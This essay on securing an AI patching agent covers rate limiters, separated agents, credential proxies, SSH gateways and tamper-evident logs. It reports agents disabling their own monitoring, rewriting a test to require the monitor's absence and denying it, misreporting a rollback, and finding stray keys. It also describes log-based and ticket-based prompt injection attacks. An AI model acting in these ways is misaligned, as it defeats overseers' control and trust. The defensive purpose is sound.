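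Limiting the agent to patch-run also improves the logs. An entry such as "apply 2291 on web-014", stored with the signed plan, gives a reviewer an almost complete account of the change. However, patch-run is new software with root rights, and Napier counted errors in privileged scripts among the main risks of automation, so it should be short enough for one careful person to read in full.

### Whoever chooses the packages has root

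The agent can't name a package or a download site, and without that limit the other limits would achieve very little. Moritz (2013) wrote on an open-source security mailing list that anyone who enables an outside repository (a collection from which servers download packages) on Debian trusts its owners with "the equivalent to root access". An agent allowed to add a repository could therefore give a stranger root access to all 200 servers, using only the approved installer.

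Servers check digital signatures to verify that software comes from a trusted source. RPM packages can carry their own signatures, but Debian packages normally don't, as a post on grep.be points out. On Debian, the repository's signature authenticates its packages indirectly. Installing a package directly from a file bypasses that protection, so the patch interface must not accept files.

Administrators should also tie each signing key to one repository. Debian Wiki's *Instructions for using a third-party repository* warns that if an administrator adds an outside supplier's key to the general list, the server may accept that supplier's signature on packages from other repositories, including Debian's own. A company that installs one monitoring tool from a small supplier could unknowingly let the supplier replace the login program.

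A valid signature shows where a package came from, but not that the package is harmless or that the update works. The Debian Wiki's page on untrusted packages describes how an attacker could steal a developer's key, break into a machine that checks uploads, or obtain the key that signs the whole archive. In each case, the servers would accept a malicious package as genuine.

The company can control which packages reach its servers by keeping a frozen snapshot, a copy of the repositories as they stood on one date. Every server patched under plan 2291 then gets the same versions. Without a snapshot, the supplier might publish a newer version at 02:50, after the canary group has passed its checks, and the remaining servers would install a version that the canary group hadn't tested. The drawback is that an urgent fix published after the snapshot has to wait for the next one. The machine that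 holds the snapshots also needs strong protection, because anyone who can change its contents can get root access on every server.

The last safeguard is the signature on the plan. Barrett and colleagues suggest signing a configuration file independently of the automation that distributes it, so that an attacker who takes over the automation still can't send a malicious file. The same separation works for patching. The signer can be a small program with fixed rules, such as signing a plan only if every package matches the snapshot and the plan removes nothing. Whether a person must also approve the plan is a separate decision. The drafts come from the servers because a signer that accepted any draft the agent wrote would add no protection.

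If limited to patching commands, even an agent under an attacker's control could install only approved updates. It could still do harm by delaying them, requesting rollbacks, or reporting success when servers had failed.

### Datadog's outage of March 2023

On 8 March 2023, an automatic update disconnected more than half of the machines at Datadog, a company that monitors other businesses' systems. No AI agent was involved. The update was a genuine security patch from Ubuntu's official source, so it would have passed a signature check.

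Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traces the outage to a systemd change made more than two years earlier. After that change, systemd's networking component deleted any routing rules it didn't recognise whenever it started. Datadog's machines needed such rules, but booting was safe because another program added them after the component had started. Installing the security patch restarted the component on running machines, so it deleted the rules and the machines lost their network connections.

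Datadog's procedure for changes was to try an update on experimental systems, move it through several test stages, and then release it to part of the smallest production region, waiting between a week and a month at each step. The patch bypassed this procedure because Datadog had never switched off Ubuntu's automatic updates, which by default ran between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC everywhere in the world. *2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023) reports that the updates took down tens of thousands of machines in five regions across three cloud providers, although the regions had no direct connection to one another.

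Bernaille says more than 60 per cent of machines were affected. *Failure is inevitable*, a later retrospective by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, gives 50 to 60 per cent. Customers could use almost nothing. Datadog restored all its services after about 27 hours and needed almost another day to fill in the historical data.

Each machine waited a random time of up to an hour before updating, which spread out the failures. The timeline in Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) shows that staff noticed a problem after three minutes but did not diagnose a global outage until 06:32, halfway through the update hour. Spreading out changes gives people time to intervene only if someone recognises the problem and has a way to stop the remaining updates.

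Datadog turned off the automatic updates. According to de Vesine and colleagues, this did not reduce security, because Datadog's normal procedure already delivered the same patches. The company with 200 servers should also turn them off once its patch interface works. If unattended-upgrades stays on, it will install packages with no plan, snapshot or canary group.

### Batches and an independent rate limiter

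The company's agent currently patches 10 canary servers and then the other 190. A more gradual schedule starts with 5 canaries, followed by batches of 15, 60 and 120. An error that appears immediately on every patched server affects 2.5 per cent of the fleet if the checks catch it in the canary group, 10 per cent if they catch it after the batch of 15, and 40 per cent if they catch it after the batch of 60.

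The agent shouldn't enforce this order itself, because it may misread a health report or an attacker may tell it to hurry. Barrett and colleagues propose a central rate limiter, a separate program that issues a permit for each machine in a rollout. They want the limiter and the automation to use different code, so that one bug is unlikely to affect both. In the patch interface, patch-run changes a server only with a fresh permit that names the server, the plan and the operation. If the agent requests permits for all 200 servers at 02:01, it gets five.

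The limiter also has to get its health results directly from the monitoring system. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work, and a patching agent could be just as wrong about a canary. Missing results must count as failures. Microsoft's agent continued a shutdown after its logging service became unavailable, and Datadog's customers received no alerts from their monitors at the start of its outage. A limiter that treated missing results as passes would release the next batch while monitoring was down. If the limiter stops working, nothing gets patched until someone repairs it.

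A 2-hour window leaves little time for monitoring. If the limiter allows 20 servers to restart at once and each group takes five minutes, the agent could restart 480 servers in that window by running the groups back to back.

| Batch | Installation and restart | Observation until | Servers patched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 02:00–02:10 | 02:30 | 5 |
| 15 | 02:30–02:40 | 02:50 | 20 |
| 60 | 02:50–03:05 | 03:15 | 80 |
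| 120 | 03:15–03:45 | 04:00 | 200 |

The canary group gets twenty minutes of observation, the longest of any batch, because it goes first and is the most likely to reveal a problem. A fault that cuts off the network at once, as at Datadog, would stop the rollout at five servers. A slow memory leak that takes an hour to cause trouble would appear on the canaries shortly after 03:00, when up to 80 servers would already have the update. A leak that takes two hours would reach all 200 servers before causing trouble.

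The company could patch the first 20 servers one Tuesday and the other 180 the next. That gives slow faults a week to appear, but leaves a known security hole open on the other 180 that week. The wait is probably worthwhile for a routine update, but probably not if attackers are already using the hole.

The choice of canaries also matters. Suppose an update breaks only a certain database set-up, found on 20 of the 200 servers. If the company picks five canaries at random, the chance that none has that set-up is 59 per cent. The chance that the first 20 servers all lack it is about 11 per cent. Choosing at least one server of each important kind works better than picking at random, if the company knows what kinds it has. At Datadog, the few servers still on the previous version of Ubuntu were unaffected, so a canary group of only those servers would have given a false all-clear.

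Lê-Quôc explains that Datadog's fault did not appear on new or freshly rebooted machines, so no obvious test would have revealed it. The patch interface should therefore check each canary both before and after the reboot.

When a check fails, the limiter should stop issuing permits and alert a person. Automatic repair should be as limited as automatic patching. Amazon's cloud detected that Datadog's machines were unreachable and replaced them with new ones. This brought many services back quickly but erased the data on the old machines' local disks. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the machines kept running without a network. Datadog's engineers restarted them through the providers' controls and recovered their disks.

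The agent couldn't have rebooted those servers through the patch interface, because a server without a network can't receive the request. The outage also hit regions that hosted Datadog's automation tools, and some recovery tools depended on the systems they were meant to repair. The company with 200 servers needs a way to restart machines through its cloud provider or its hardware, using an account the agent doesn't have. It should also exclude the machine that runs the plan signer and the rate limiter from the nightly run, and have an engineer patch it during the day.

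## Separating maintenance rights from interactive help

With the patch interface, the night run no longer holds the root key. But engineers still want help during the day, and a company could easily give the daytime helper a root login so that it can look into anything they ask about. Everyone who can chat with the helper then has some root access through it, including engineers the company never trusted with it.

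### The confused deputy

A helper that also holds maintenance rights can do damage even when nobody attacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

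Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have used the customer's rights for the debugging output and its own rights for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which rights to use for each. Security engineers now call any program with high rights a confused deputy if someone who lacks those rights can get the program to use them.

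Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later, and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the customer hands the compiler a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler then never applies its own rights to the customer's file.

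At the company with 200 servers, an engineer on the web team who has no root access is investigating a connection error. She asks the helper to show her a configuration file that she can't open on the database server db-007. The helper has root, and the request looks like ordinary troubleshooting, so it prints the file, including the database password. The server's log records a root login by the helper but nothing about the engineer.

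A list of forbidden requests would be even harder to complete than a list of forbidden files. Customers could misdirect Hardy's compiler only through a file name, whereas an engineer can misdirect the helper with any request she can put into words.

### Whose authority a session carries

Microsoft ran into this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which whole teams share. Its redesign follows the rule that the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. Microsoft describes four roles. Readers can observe the agent, and users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators manage what the team shares, such as memory and connections to other systems, but can't approve high-privilege actions. Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority for them.

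The caller's role takes effect before the model starts reasoning. It determines which tools the agent has in that session, which resources it can reach, which memory it can read or change, and which credentials the system uses for it. If the company applied this rule, the web engineer's session could not open the file on db-007 because she can't open it herself. As in Hardy's scheme, whoever makes the request also supplies the authority for it.

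Microsoft's product documentation differs from this account. It lists three built-in roles (Reader, Standard User and Administrator) and no operator. A Standard User can ask for a fix, which the agent drafts and an administrator approves, but can also upload documents to the agent's shared knowledge base. If the agent later relies on such a document in an administrator's session, the Standard User has changed how the agent behaves for other people.

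The agent's own rights also do not fully limit what it can do. According to Microsoft, when the agent's identity lacks permission for an operation, the system shows a person the details and asks for approval. If the person approves, the operation runs with that person's credentials, which the system does not keep afterwards.

This fallback technically follows the rule, since someone who holds the right lends it for one operation. But a company that gives its agent no permission to delete backups expects a deletion to fail. With the fallback, the attempt prompts an administrator who probably does have permission. If the deletion was suggested by a Standard User, or by text that an attacker planted in a log, the administrator becomes the confused deputy. At 02:40, with an update stuck on a full disk, an offer to delete some old files will be welcome. The researcher who completed a login for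 Microsoft's agent did so simply because the agent asked.

A maintenance agent should therefore have no such fallback. A refused operation should stay refused until an engineer logs in and does the work. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent in autonomous mode uses its own identity directly, which suits a night run better. A night run has no caller whose rights could limit the agent, so the company has to set the agent's rights in advance, as it does with the patchbot account.

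### Text from people with fewer rights

Limiting a session to the caller's rights doesn't help when the caller is an administrator and the instructions come from somebody else. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling support tickets. He set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One categorized tickets, and the other could read and edit records.

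Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent reading it: copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and find a more capable agent if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator asked the sorting agent to handle the ticket, that agent recruited the record-editing agent, which made the copy with the administrator's rights. The user could then read the confidential text in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

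The two agents could work together because ServiceNow by default grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, and it made the risks clearer in its documentation. AppOmni recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. AppOmni sells software for monitoring agents, but this advice costs nothing to follow.

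Unlike filing a ticket, planting text in a web server's log doesn't require an account. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested this kind of attack on agents that diagnose and repair faults. Their program sent faulty requests to a web application so that it would log errors containing the attackers' text. The text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful remedy, such as adding a hostile package repository, going back to a version with a known security hole, or weakening the configuration.

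Across 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, the agent adopted the attackers' remedy 90 per cent of the time, averaging 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 runs in which the agent started on a schedule, much as a patching agent does, rather than in response to an alert. Ten standard injections of the "ignore all previous instructions" kind never worked, so a company that tests its agent only with those would badly overestimate its resistance to attack.

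The patch interface would block the hostile repository, but an agent that read in the log that last night's update caused today's errors would have good reason to use the rollback operation. That is one reason each rollback must pass the rate limiter.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and error reports, gave them to eight models, and intercepted the commands the models tried to run. When the prompt invited the models to fix problems, the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to carry out fixes cut this share to under 2 per cent for every model except Llama, for which it was still 30 per cent.

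The zero is only partly reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ran dangerous commands that it had devised itself in 19.4 per cent of the trials. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials on harmless logs, some of which described finished repairs. It apparently treated these records of past work as tasks to do, and old tickets contain many such records.

Having the helper read the logs and pass on a summary is not a safe alternative. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) hid text in security logs and asked GPT-4o mini to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With no defences, text imitating the end of the log and a verdict of "benign" corrupted 96 per cent of them, mostly by making the model omit the attack or play it down. Marking the log fields as untrusted and restricting the model to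 a fixed set of answers lowered this to 38 per cent. Across all attacks and tasks, the same defences reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. The study tested only one small model, which is now old, but a maintenance agent that received a corrupted summary could not tell that something was missing.

Removing the attacker's words worked much better. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that substitutes a placeholder for the contents of every field an outsider can fill. A failed login, for example, appears as a failed login by "User#12", whatever username was entered. With the filter on, none of their attacks succeeded. On 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without the filter and 17 times with it. That is too few runs to rule out a modest loss in performance. The filter also protects only the fields found in its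 set-up phase, and Pasquini and colleagues advise checking its patterns by hand.

### What must be separate

The helper and the maintenance agent can use the same model. Between sessions, a model retains only what the harness supplies, so the company has to separate the systems around the model.

| | Daytime helper | Maintenance agent | What could happen if they shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The engineer's own rights, read-only on servers | patchbot | Engineers could borrow maintenance rights, and the logs would not show who asked |
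| Credentials | Issued to the engineer's session | The patchbot key | The helper could patch at midday |
| Running process | One for each conversation | Started for the window, on a machine the helper can't reach | The helper could read the key from files or memory |
| Tools | Search, server status, change-request form | The five patch operations | A persuasive request could reach the patch interface |
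| Conversation history | Stays with the engineer's session | Starts empty each night | An afternoon's remark could steer the night run |
| Long-term memory | The helper's own notes | Notes that only authorised engineers can edit | Anyone who can chat could change future runs |

A company might separate the agents' accounts and keys and stop there, since those are what people usually mean by access. Suppose both agents still share one long-term memory. On Monday the web engineer tells the helper that db-007 mustn't restart while her team is testing, and the helper saves a note. The tests end on Thursday, but nobody deletes the note. Every Tuesday for months, the maintenance agent reads it and skips db-007, which falls further behind on security updates.

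The engineer had no authority to exempt a server from patching, but she got one exempted by telling the helper something that was true at the time. The maintenance agent used the right account and key. The fault was a request that the agent never sent, so the patch interface had nothing to reject.

Microsoft treats shared memory as a form of the confused deputy problem, along with shared connectors, skills (saved instructions for a task) and hooks (code that runs at set points in the agent's work). A wiki page can cause the same problem if the maintenance agent starts each night by reading patching instructions from it and the helper can edit it, because the page then serves as shared memory.

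Real systems combine these ingredients. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a production operations bot that reads customers' tickets and keeps a memory of its earlier responses. The ticket form offers a template but accepts any text, so the bot could carry a customer's wording from one ticket into its handling of the next. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent permanently keeps summaries of symptoms and successful repairs and discards the raw results of its queries. That helps protect customers' data, but summarising is a poor way to keep instructions out, given how easily planted text corrupted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

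### A change request from chat to the night run

Engineers have information to pass to the night run, and if the company provides no way to do so, they will probably improvise one. The company therefore allows the helper one link to the night run, which is to file a change request, a short record with fixed fields.

```
kind          defer
server        db-007
window        2026-12-08
reason        long-running-job
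requested_by  r.castro    (added by the login service)
```

The company accepts two kinds of request: "defer", which leaves one server out of one window, and "withdraw", which cancels an earlier deferral. The reason for a request comes from a fixed list. The engineer can explain more fully in the ticket, but the maintenance agent never receives it. The link carries no free text because telling a model to treat text as data would only be another instruction, which the model might not follow.

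On Monday 7 December at 15:10, the web engineer tells the helper that db-007 is running a data import that will finish on Wednesday, and asks it to prevent that night's restart. The helper has no tool that reaches the patch interface, so it fills in the request form, which the chat program displays outside the conversation. The engineer checks the fields and submits the form with her own login. She does this herself because the helper may have read an instruction that day to file a request in her name, as the ServiceNow agents acted in the administrator's name.

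An ordinary program with no model in it then checks the request. It confirms that db-007 exists, that the engineer's team is responsible for it, that the date is the next window, that nobody deferred the same server last week, and that no urgent security update is waiting. If any check fails, the program rejects the request and gives a reason from another fixed list. This request passes, so the program stores it as number 8841 in a file that both agents can read but not change.

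When the window opens at 02:00, the rate limiter reads request 8841 and blocks permits for db-007 until the following week. The maintenance agent receives the same fields and works through the other 199 servers. If it overlooks the deferral and sends "apply" to db-007, patch-run requests a permit but doesn't get one. On Tuesday morning the helper looks up the request and tells the engineer that its status is "deferred". The deferral covers a single window, so db-007 automatically returns to the list on 15 December.

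A fixed format can still contain a wrong value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a defence called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model plans the actions from the user's request alone, and another handles untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. The system followed the planned steps exactly and let the attacker in.

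The same trick could work on the web engineer if the helper copied the server's name from a ticket. An attacker who has found a vulnerability in another server would gain a week by getting that server's name into the form. The program would reject another team's server, and the engineer might notice the wrong name before submitting, but a similar name from her own team's list could get past both checks.

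### SEAGENT's rules on information flow

A company with dozens of agents can't design every link by hand. Ji and colleagues propose SEAGENT, a general mechanism that tracks information as it moves between agents and tools and blocks dangerous routes.

The SEAGENT paper defines privilege escalation strictly. For a user's request *q*, let *T(q)* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside *T(q)*. A message to another agent counts as an action, so the definition covers an attacker's orders passed along by another agent as well as direct misuse of a tool. Because nobody knows *T(q)* in advance, SEAGENT approximates it with rules.

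In SEAGENT, an administrator first labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels show whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. They also show whether its results are private and whether anyone has vetted them. An agent's label shows whether it comes from a verified source, and a database's labels show whether it has been vetted and whether it is private. While the agents work, SEAGENT records each transfer of information as an arrow in a graph. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT checks the path leading to it against the rules and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

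One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them. Another blocks write or execute operations of moderate or high sensitivity if unvetted external information has flowed into them. Under that rule, an agent that had read raw web logs from an outside source could not restart a server in the same run. An administrator would have to assign the two jobs to separate agents with a vetted link between them, much like the arrangement described above.

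Ji and colleagues tested SEAGENT on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, which has 74 tools for tasks such as banking and travel, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82 per cent against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAGENT. SEAGENT also blocked every attack in the extended InjecAgent, including those that hid instructions in a database. The rule checks took a few milliseconds on average.

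These results assume correct labels. A model proposed the labels for the test tools and people corrected them, knowing which tools were in the test. In a real company, someone might reasonably label a web server's log "local" because the file is on the company's own machine. The rule about external information would then not apply to the log, and SEAGENT allows any action that matches no rule.

The evidence on confused deputy attacks is much thinner than the evidence behind the headline figures. Ji and colleagues found no large collection of such attacks, so they worked through a single case, in which a web-search agent from an untrusted source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAGENT blocked the request. They also measured the speed and success of agent teams on travel and mortgage tasks, but switched the rules off because the tools were simulated. That test therefore can't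 show how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

With a single agent, SEAGENT wrongly blocked about 5 per cent of tasks that needed three or more tools and none that needed fewer. Both mistakes followed a Wikipedia search, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. That would prevent these false alarms, but the system would then treat pages that anyone can edit as trusted. An administrator whose patching agent keeps stopping at 03:00 would be tempted to label its logs as trusted too.

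### Diagnosis at night

The main objection to separation is that faults are easier to understand with all the evidence in one place. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a system for telecom faults that combines tickets, past cases, logs and technical documentation, because operations teams piece their answers together from all four.

Suppose db-019 fails its health check at 03:10. The maintenance agent sees only the word "unhealthy". On Monday afternoon, an engineer told the helper that she had moved this database's files to a new disk, which would explain the failure. The company pays for two agents and maintains two sets of instructions and notes, but the maintenance agent still lacks the information it needs.

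The usual reply is to share read access but not write access. Both agents may read the server inventory, the change calendar and the monitoring results, but neither can write anything the other reads, except the change request. This would have prevented the forgotten note about db-007. But it doesn't make tickets and logs safe to read, because customers and strangers write those. The maintenance agent should get only their fixed fields, or text passed through a filter like the one Pasquini and colleagues built.

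The full evidence can go to a separate diagnosis session that reads everything, including the helper's notes, but has no key to the patch interface and can't send data outside the company. Shah likewise argues that planted text can't make a debugging agent run commands on a server if the agent can only read. When db-019 fails, the rate limiter stops issuing permits, and the diagnosis session writes a report for the engineer on call. The maintenance agent doesn't receive the report, since that would again expose the attacker's text to an agent that can act.

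This arrangement wakes someone up. An agent with full access might have avoided that, but it might also have been wrong. On 987 real fault tickets, ASTRA's reports identified at least the right family of components 59.9 per cent of the time. That accuracy is useful to an engineer looking for a place to start, but much too low for an agent to repair a production database unattended.

Planted text can still mislead the engineer. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to the attacker's explanation, such as the exact version of the web server, which made it more convincing. ASTRA links each claim in its reports to the passage that supports it. With such a link, the engineer on call can see that the advice to roll back came from an address a visitor typed into a browser.

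## Keeping credentials and controls out of the agent's reach

The patchbot key permits only five operations, but the agent may find a key that permits more. Suppose an engineer setting up the agent's machine left a copy of her root key in a directory that every account can read. When an update fails at 02:40, the agent looks for another way to finish and finds her key. PocketOS lost its database after a similar search. An agent can also bypass its limited permissions by editing the software that enforces them.

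### Stray keys and editable rules

Stray credentials are common. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a report on securing AI agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found them in shell start-up files, in project settings and in configuration files that any account could read. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that agent systems still lack standard practices for handling secrets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that many of these secrets, like a copied SSH key, work for whoever holds them, including a hijacked agent.

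Editable rules let agents at OpenAI weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in October and that the agents were working on other tasks at the time. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases. In one, an agent ordered the alerts suppressed, and a second agent working for it emptied the lists of alert recipients. The monitor kept recording, but nobody got an alert. In the other, an agent's changes removed the monitor and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The agent then denied having removed the monitor.

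Both agents could reach the monitoring settings during ordinary engineering work, and neither was attacking anything. The patching agent would be in the same position if it could edit patch-gate, the rate limiter's batch sizes or its own harness settings.

### Microsoft's redesign of Azure SRE Agent

At first, Microsoft kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. It had copied this layout from coding assistants, which usually have a person watching. The agent that replaced its expired GitHub credential had found the login procedure in the harness's source code. More checks inside the harness would not have helped much, because code on the same machine can read a check, change it or shut it down.

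Microsoft has since split the system in two. The model's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted environment, while the commands and scripts that the model writes run in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own microVM. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host machine's kernel. The two halves communicate only through a narrow set of structured requests. The agent can read files and start programs inside the microVM, but the software that sets its tools, policy and credentials is outside. According to Microsoft's product documentation, each tool call also starts a fresh process, and the system ends that process and everything it started when the call finishes.

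By default, the microVM can't send data out. All its traffic goes through a proxy that the agent can't modify, and the proxy permits only approved destinations. If the agent tries to send a screenshot to a public text-recognition service, the request fails.

A list of approved destinations does not protect credentials, however. An agent that works with GitHub has to be able to reach GitHub, so an attacker can have it post a stolen credential there. Microsoft therefore keeps real credentials out of the microVM. When git asks for a credential in its usual way, it receives a handle, a string that works only at the proxy.

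Suppose the agent is uploading one branch of code to one repository. Git includes the handle in its request, and the proxy checks that this upload is still the active tool call, that the request would update only that branch of that repository, and that nobody has used the handle before. The proxy then adds a short-lived real credential to the request. If a malicious script copies the handle and tries it on another repository, the proxy doesn't add the credential. Microsoft did not have to rewrite git or its other command-line tools for this.

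The proxy in *Caging the Agents* is simpler. It sits beside each agent, adds the right key to each request, and limits the destination, size and rate of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get the keys, but can still send any request the proxy allows. Microsoft's handles leave less to misuse because each handle is tied to a single operation.

Microsoft's product documentation is less consistent on this point. One passage describes a separate identity service giving a short-lived token to the tool's process, while another says that the proxy attaches the token and tool code never handles it. The documentation's claim that credential theft is "structurally impossible" would be hard to defend if the tool's process receives a token, since a malicious script in that process could read it. The handles described in Microsoft's engineering account support a much stronger claim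 of protection, although that account reports no tests of the design.

### An SSH gateway for the 200 servers

Handles don't transfer directly to SSH. A web request carries a token that a proxy can swap, but an SSH client proves its identity by signing data specific to the connection. One common arrangement keeps the private key in a separate program, confusingly called an SSH agent, that signs on request. An AI agent that calls this program can't copy the key, but can use it to log in to any server that accepts it and do whatever the account allows.

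*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) rejects that arrangement for this reason. It uses a credential broker, a service outside the agent that holds the real credentials, opens the SSH connection and runs the command on the agent's behalf. Each grant names a server, an account and a command template, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. The broker also checks the server's identity key against a stored copy, so an attacker can't redirect the connection to a different machine with the same name.

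CapSeal raised the median time for an SSH command from 7.47 to 7.68 milliseconds, which is negligible for a job that takes minutes, although the measurement excluded connection set-up time. Jin and colleagues also tried to make the system reveal an SSH key or run a forbidden command. Every attempt failed, both against CapSeal and against the two set-ups without it, so these tests don't show that CapSeal improves SSH security. In the tests with web keys, both of those set-ups leaked the key every time, while CapSeal never did.

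CapSeal's broker runs on the same machine as the agent and is not designed to stop an attacker with root there. The company with 200 servers instead puts its gateway on a separate machine. The company creates a new patchbot key, because the old one may have been copied, and stores the private half only on the gateway. Each server's key list now restricts patchbot logins to the gateway's address.

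A command template would have the same weakness as a sudo list if a permitted program could start others. The gateway therefore passes on only the five operations of the patch interface. At 02:31 on 8 December, with the batch of 15 under way, one "apply" request takes this path:

1. The model calls its "apply" tool with two values, web-014 and 2291.
2. The harness sends the values to the gateway, with proof of which machine they come from.
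3. The gateway checks that this machine may request patching operations and that both values are well formed. It then writes the SSH request itself.
4. The gateway sends an entry to the log server and waits for confirmation. If none arrives, it refuses the request.
5. The gateway connects to web-014, checks the server's identity key, logs in as patchbot and sends "apply 2291".
6. On web-014, patch-gate and patch-run check the request, the signed plan and the rate limiter's permit, and install the updates.
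7. The gateway receives the result, rejects anything outside the expected fields, logs it and passes it to the harness.
8. The model reads that web-014 has applied plan 2291 and needs a reboot.

The proof in step 2 is a credential, so the agent's machine still holds one. It is much less useful to an attacker than an SSH key, and the company can make it harder to steal. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that ties each token to the identity of the program it was issued to, which makes a copied token useless elsewhere.

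The gateway mainly gives the company with 200 servers one place to record every request and block further requests. It adds only modest protection against key theft, because a thief who copied the old patchbot key could request only five operations, and only from one address. The gateway would matter far more at a company that patches through Ansible, where the key behind it gives general root access.

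### Blind spots in recorded sessions

Some gateways give the user an ordinary shell on the server and record the session. This is tempting for an agent because nobody has to write a patch interface. *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, documentation from Teleport, which sells such a gateway, explains that a standard recording captures only what appears on the terminal. A user can therefore disguise a command by encoding it, or hide it by turning off the display of typed text. When a user runs a script, the recording shows the output but not the commands inside the script.

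Teleport's enhanced recording also logs each program that runs and each network connection. But Teleport warns that a user with root can interfere with the recording, and that work passed to a background service such as systemd may not be recorded. Both warnings apply to patching, which requires root and restarts services through systemd.

Patching can also destroy a recording stored on the server, because reboots and full disks are ordinary events in a maintenance window. Red Hat warns that recordings can disappear when a server reboots. HashiCorp's *building resiliency into boundary session recording* describes recordings that stop and become unreadable when the local disk fills up during a session.

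### Logs the agent can't alter

The company keeps its log on a separate server that accepts new entries from the gateway but has no command to change or delete old ones. The agent has no account there.

Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one to make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. If an attacker edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses such a chain in a gateway for agents and explains that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite every entry and recompute every hash undetected, unless a copy of the latest hash exists elsewhere. The company can put that copy in its ticket system at the end of each window.

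A hash chain doesn't reveal actions that were never logged, so the company also compares the gateway's log with the rate limiter's list of permits and the record that patch-run keeps on each server. If patch-run changed web-014 and the gateway's log has no matching request, somebody reached the server another way.

### A stop switch outside the agent

If an engineer sees something going wrong at 02:55 and tells the agent to stop, the agent might misunderstand, or its machine might not respond. The company therefore needs a stop switch that acts on other systems. When the engineer uses it, the rate limiter stops issuing permits, the gateway refuses new requests, and the agent's machine shuts down.

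Installations already in progress should still finish, so patch-run has to continue even if its connection to the gateway drops. At 02:55, the servers in the batch of 60 that already have permits complete their installations but don't reboot, since a reboot needs a separate permit. They may keep running the old code until someone restarts them. The last 120 servers remain untouched.

Anyone on duty should be able to use the switch without approval, since a false alarm means losing only one night's patching. Zorz reports that neither OpenAI episode received the severity rating that pages the security team immediately, and that no system stopped either run automatically. An automatic trigger is useful, but a person must be able to stop the agent without waiting for one. The trigger's settings and the list of people it alerts also belong on a machine the agent can't change.

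### Leftover keys on the servers

The gateway controls only the logins that pass through it. NIST describes how a person can generate a key pair, add the public key to an account's authorized keys and then log in with any SSH program, bypassing the system that records administrators' actions. Such a key can go unnoticed for years. The agent had root on all 200 servers until recently, so it could have added keys too.

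NIST recommends that the company inventory its SSH keys by collecting every public key from every account on every server. The company then looks for an owner and a reason for each key and removes those that have neither. It moves the key lists to directories that only root can change and configures SSH to ignore lists anywhere else. It also restricts the remaining automated keys to specific commands and addresses, replaces old key pairs, and has each server log which key each login used.

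NIST suggests watching the logs for 6 to 12 months before removing keys that appear unused, because some are used only for rare jobs such as disaster recovery tests. If an administrator deletes such a key after a month without use, it may be missing when it is needed in a real disaster.

The company should repeat the comparison after every patching window, since package scripts run as root and could add a key. An unexpected key should trigger an alert, but NIST advises caution about removing keys automatically, because doing so can disable something critical.

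NIST considers a complete inventory of private keys infeasible, since they are small enough to write down on paper. The company can still list the public keys that its servers accept, and a private key gives access only if it matches one of these public keys.

### Ways around the gateway

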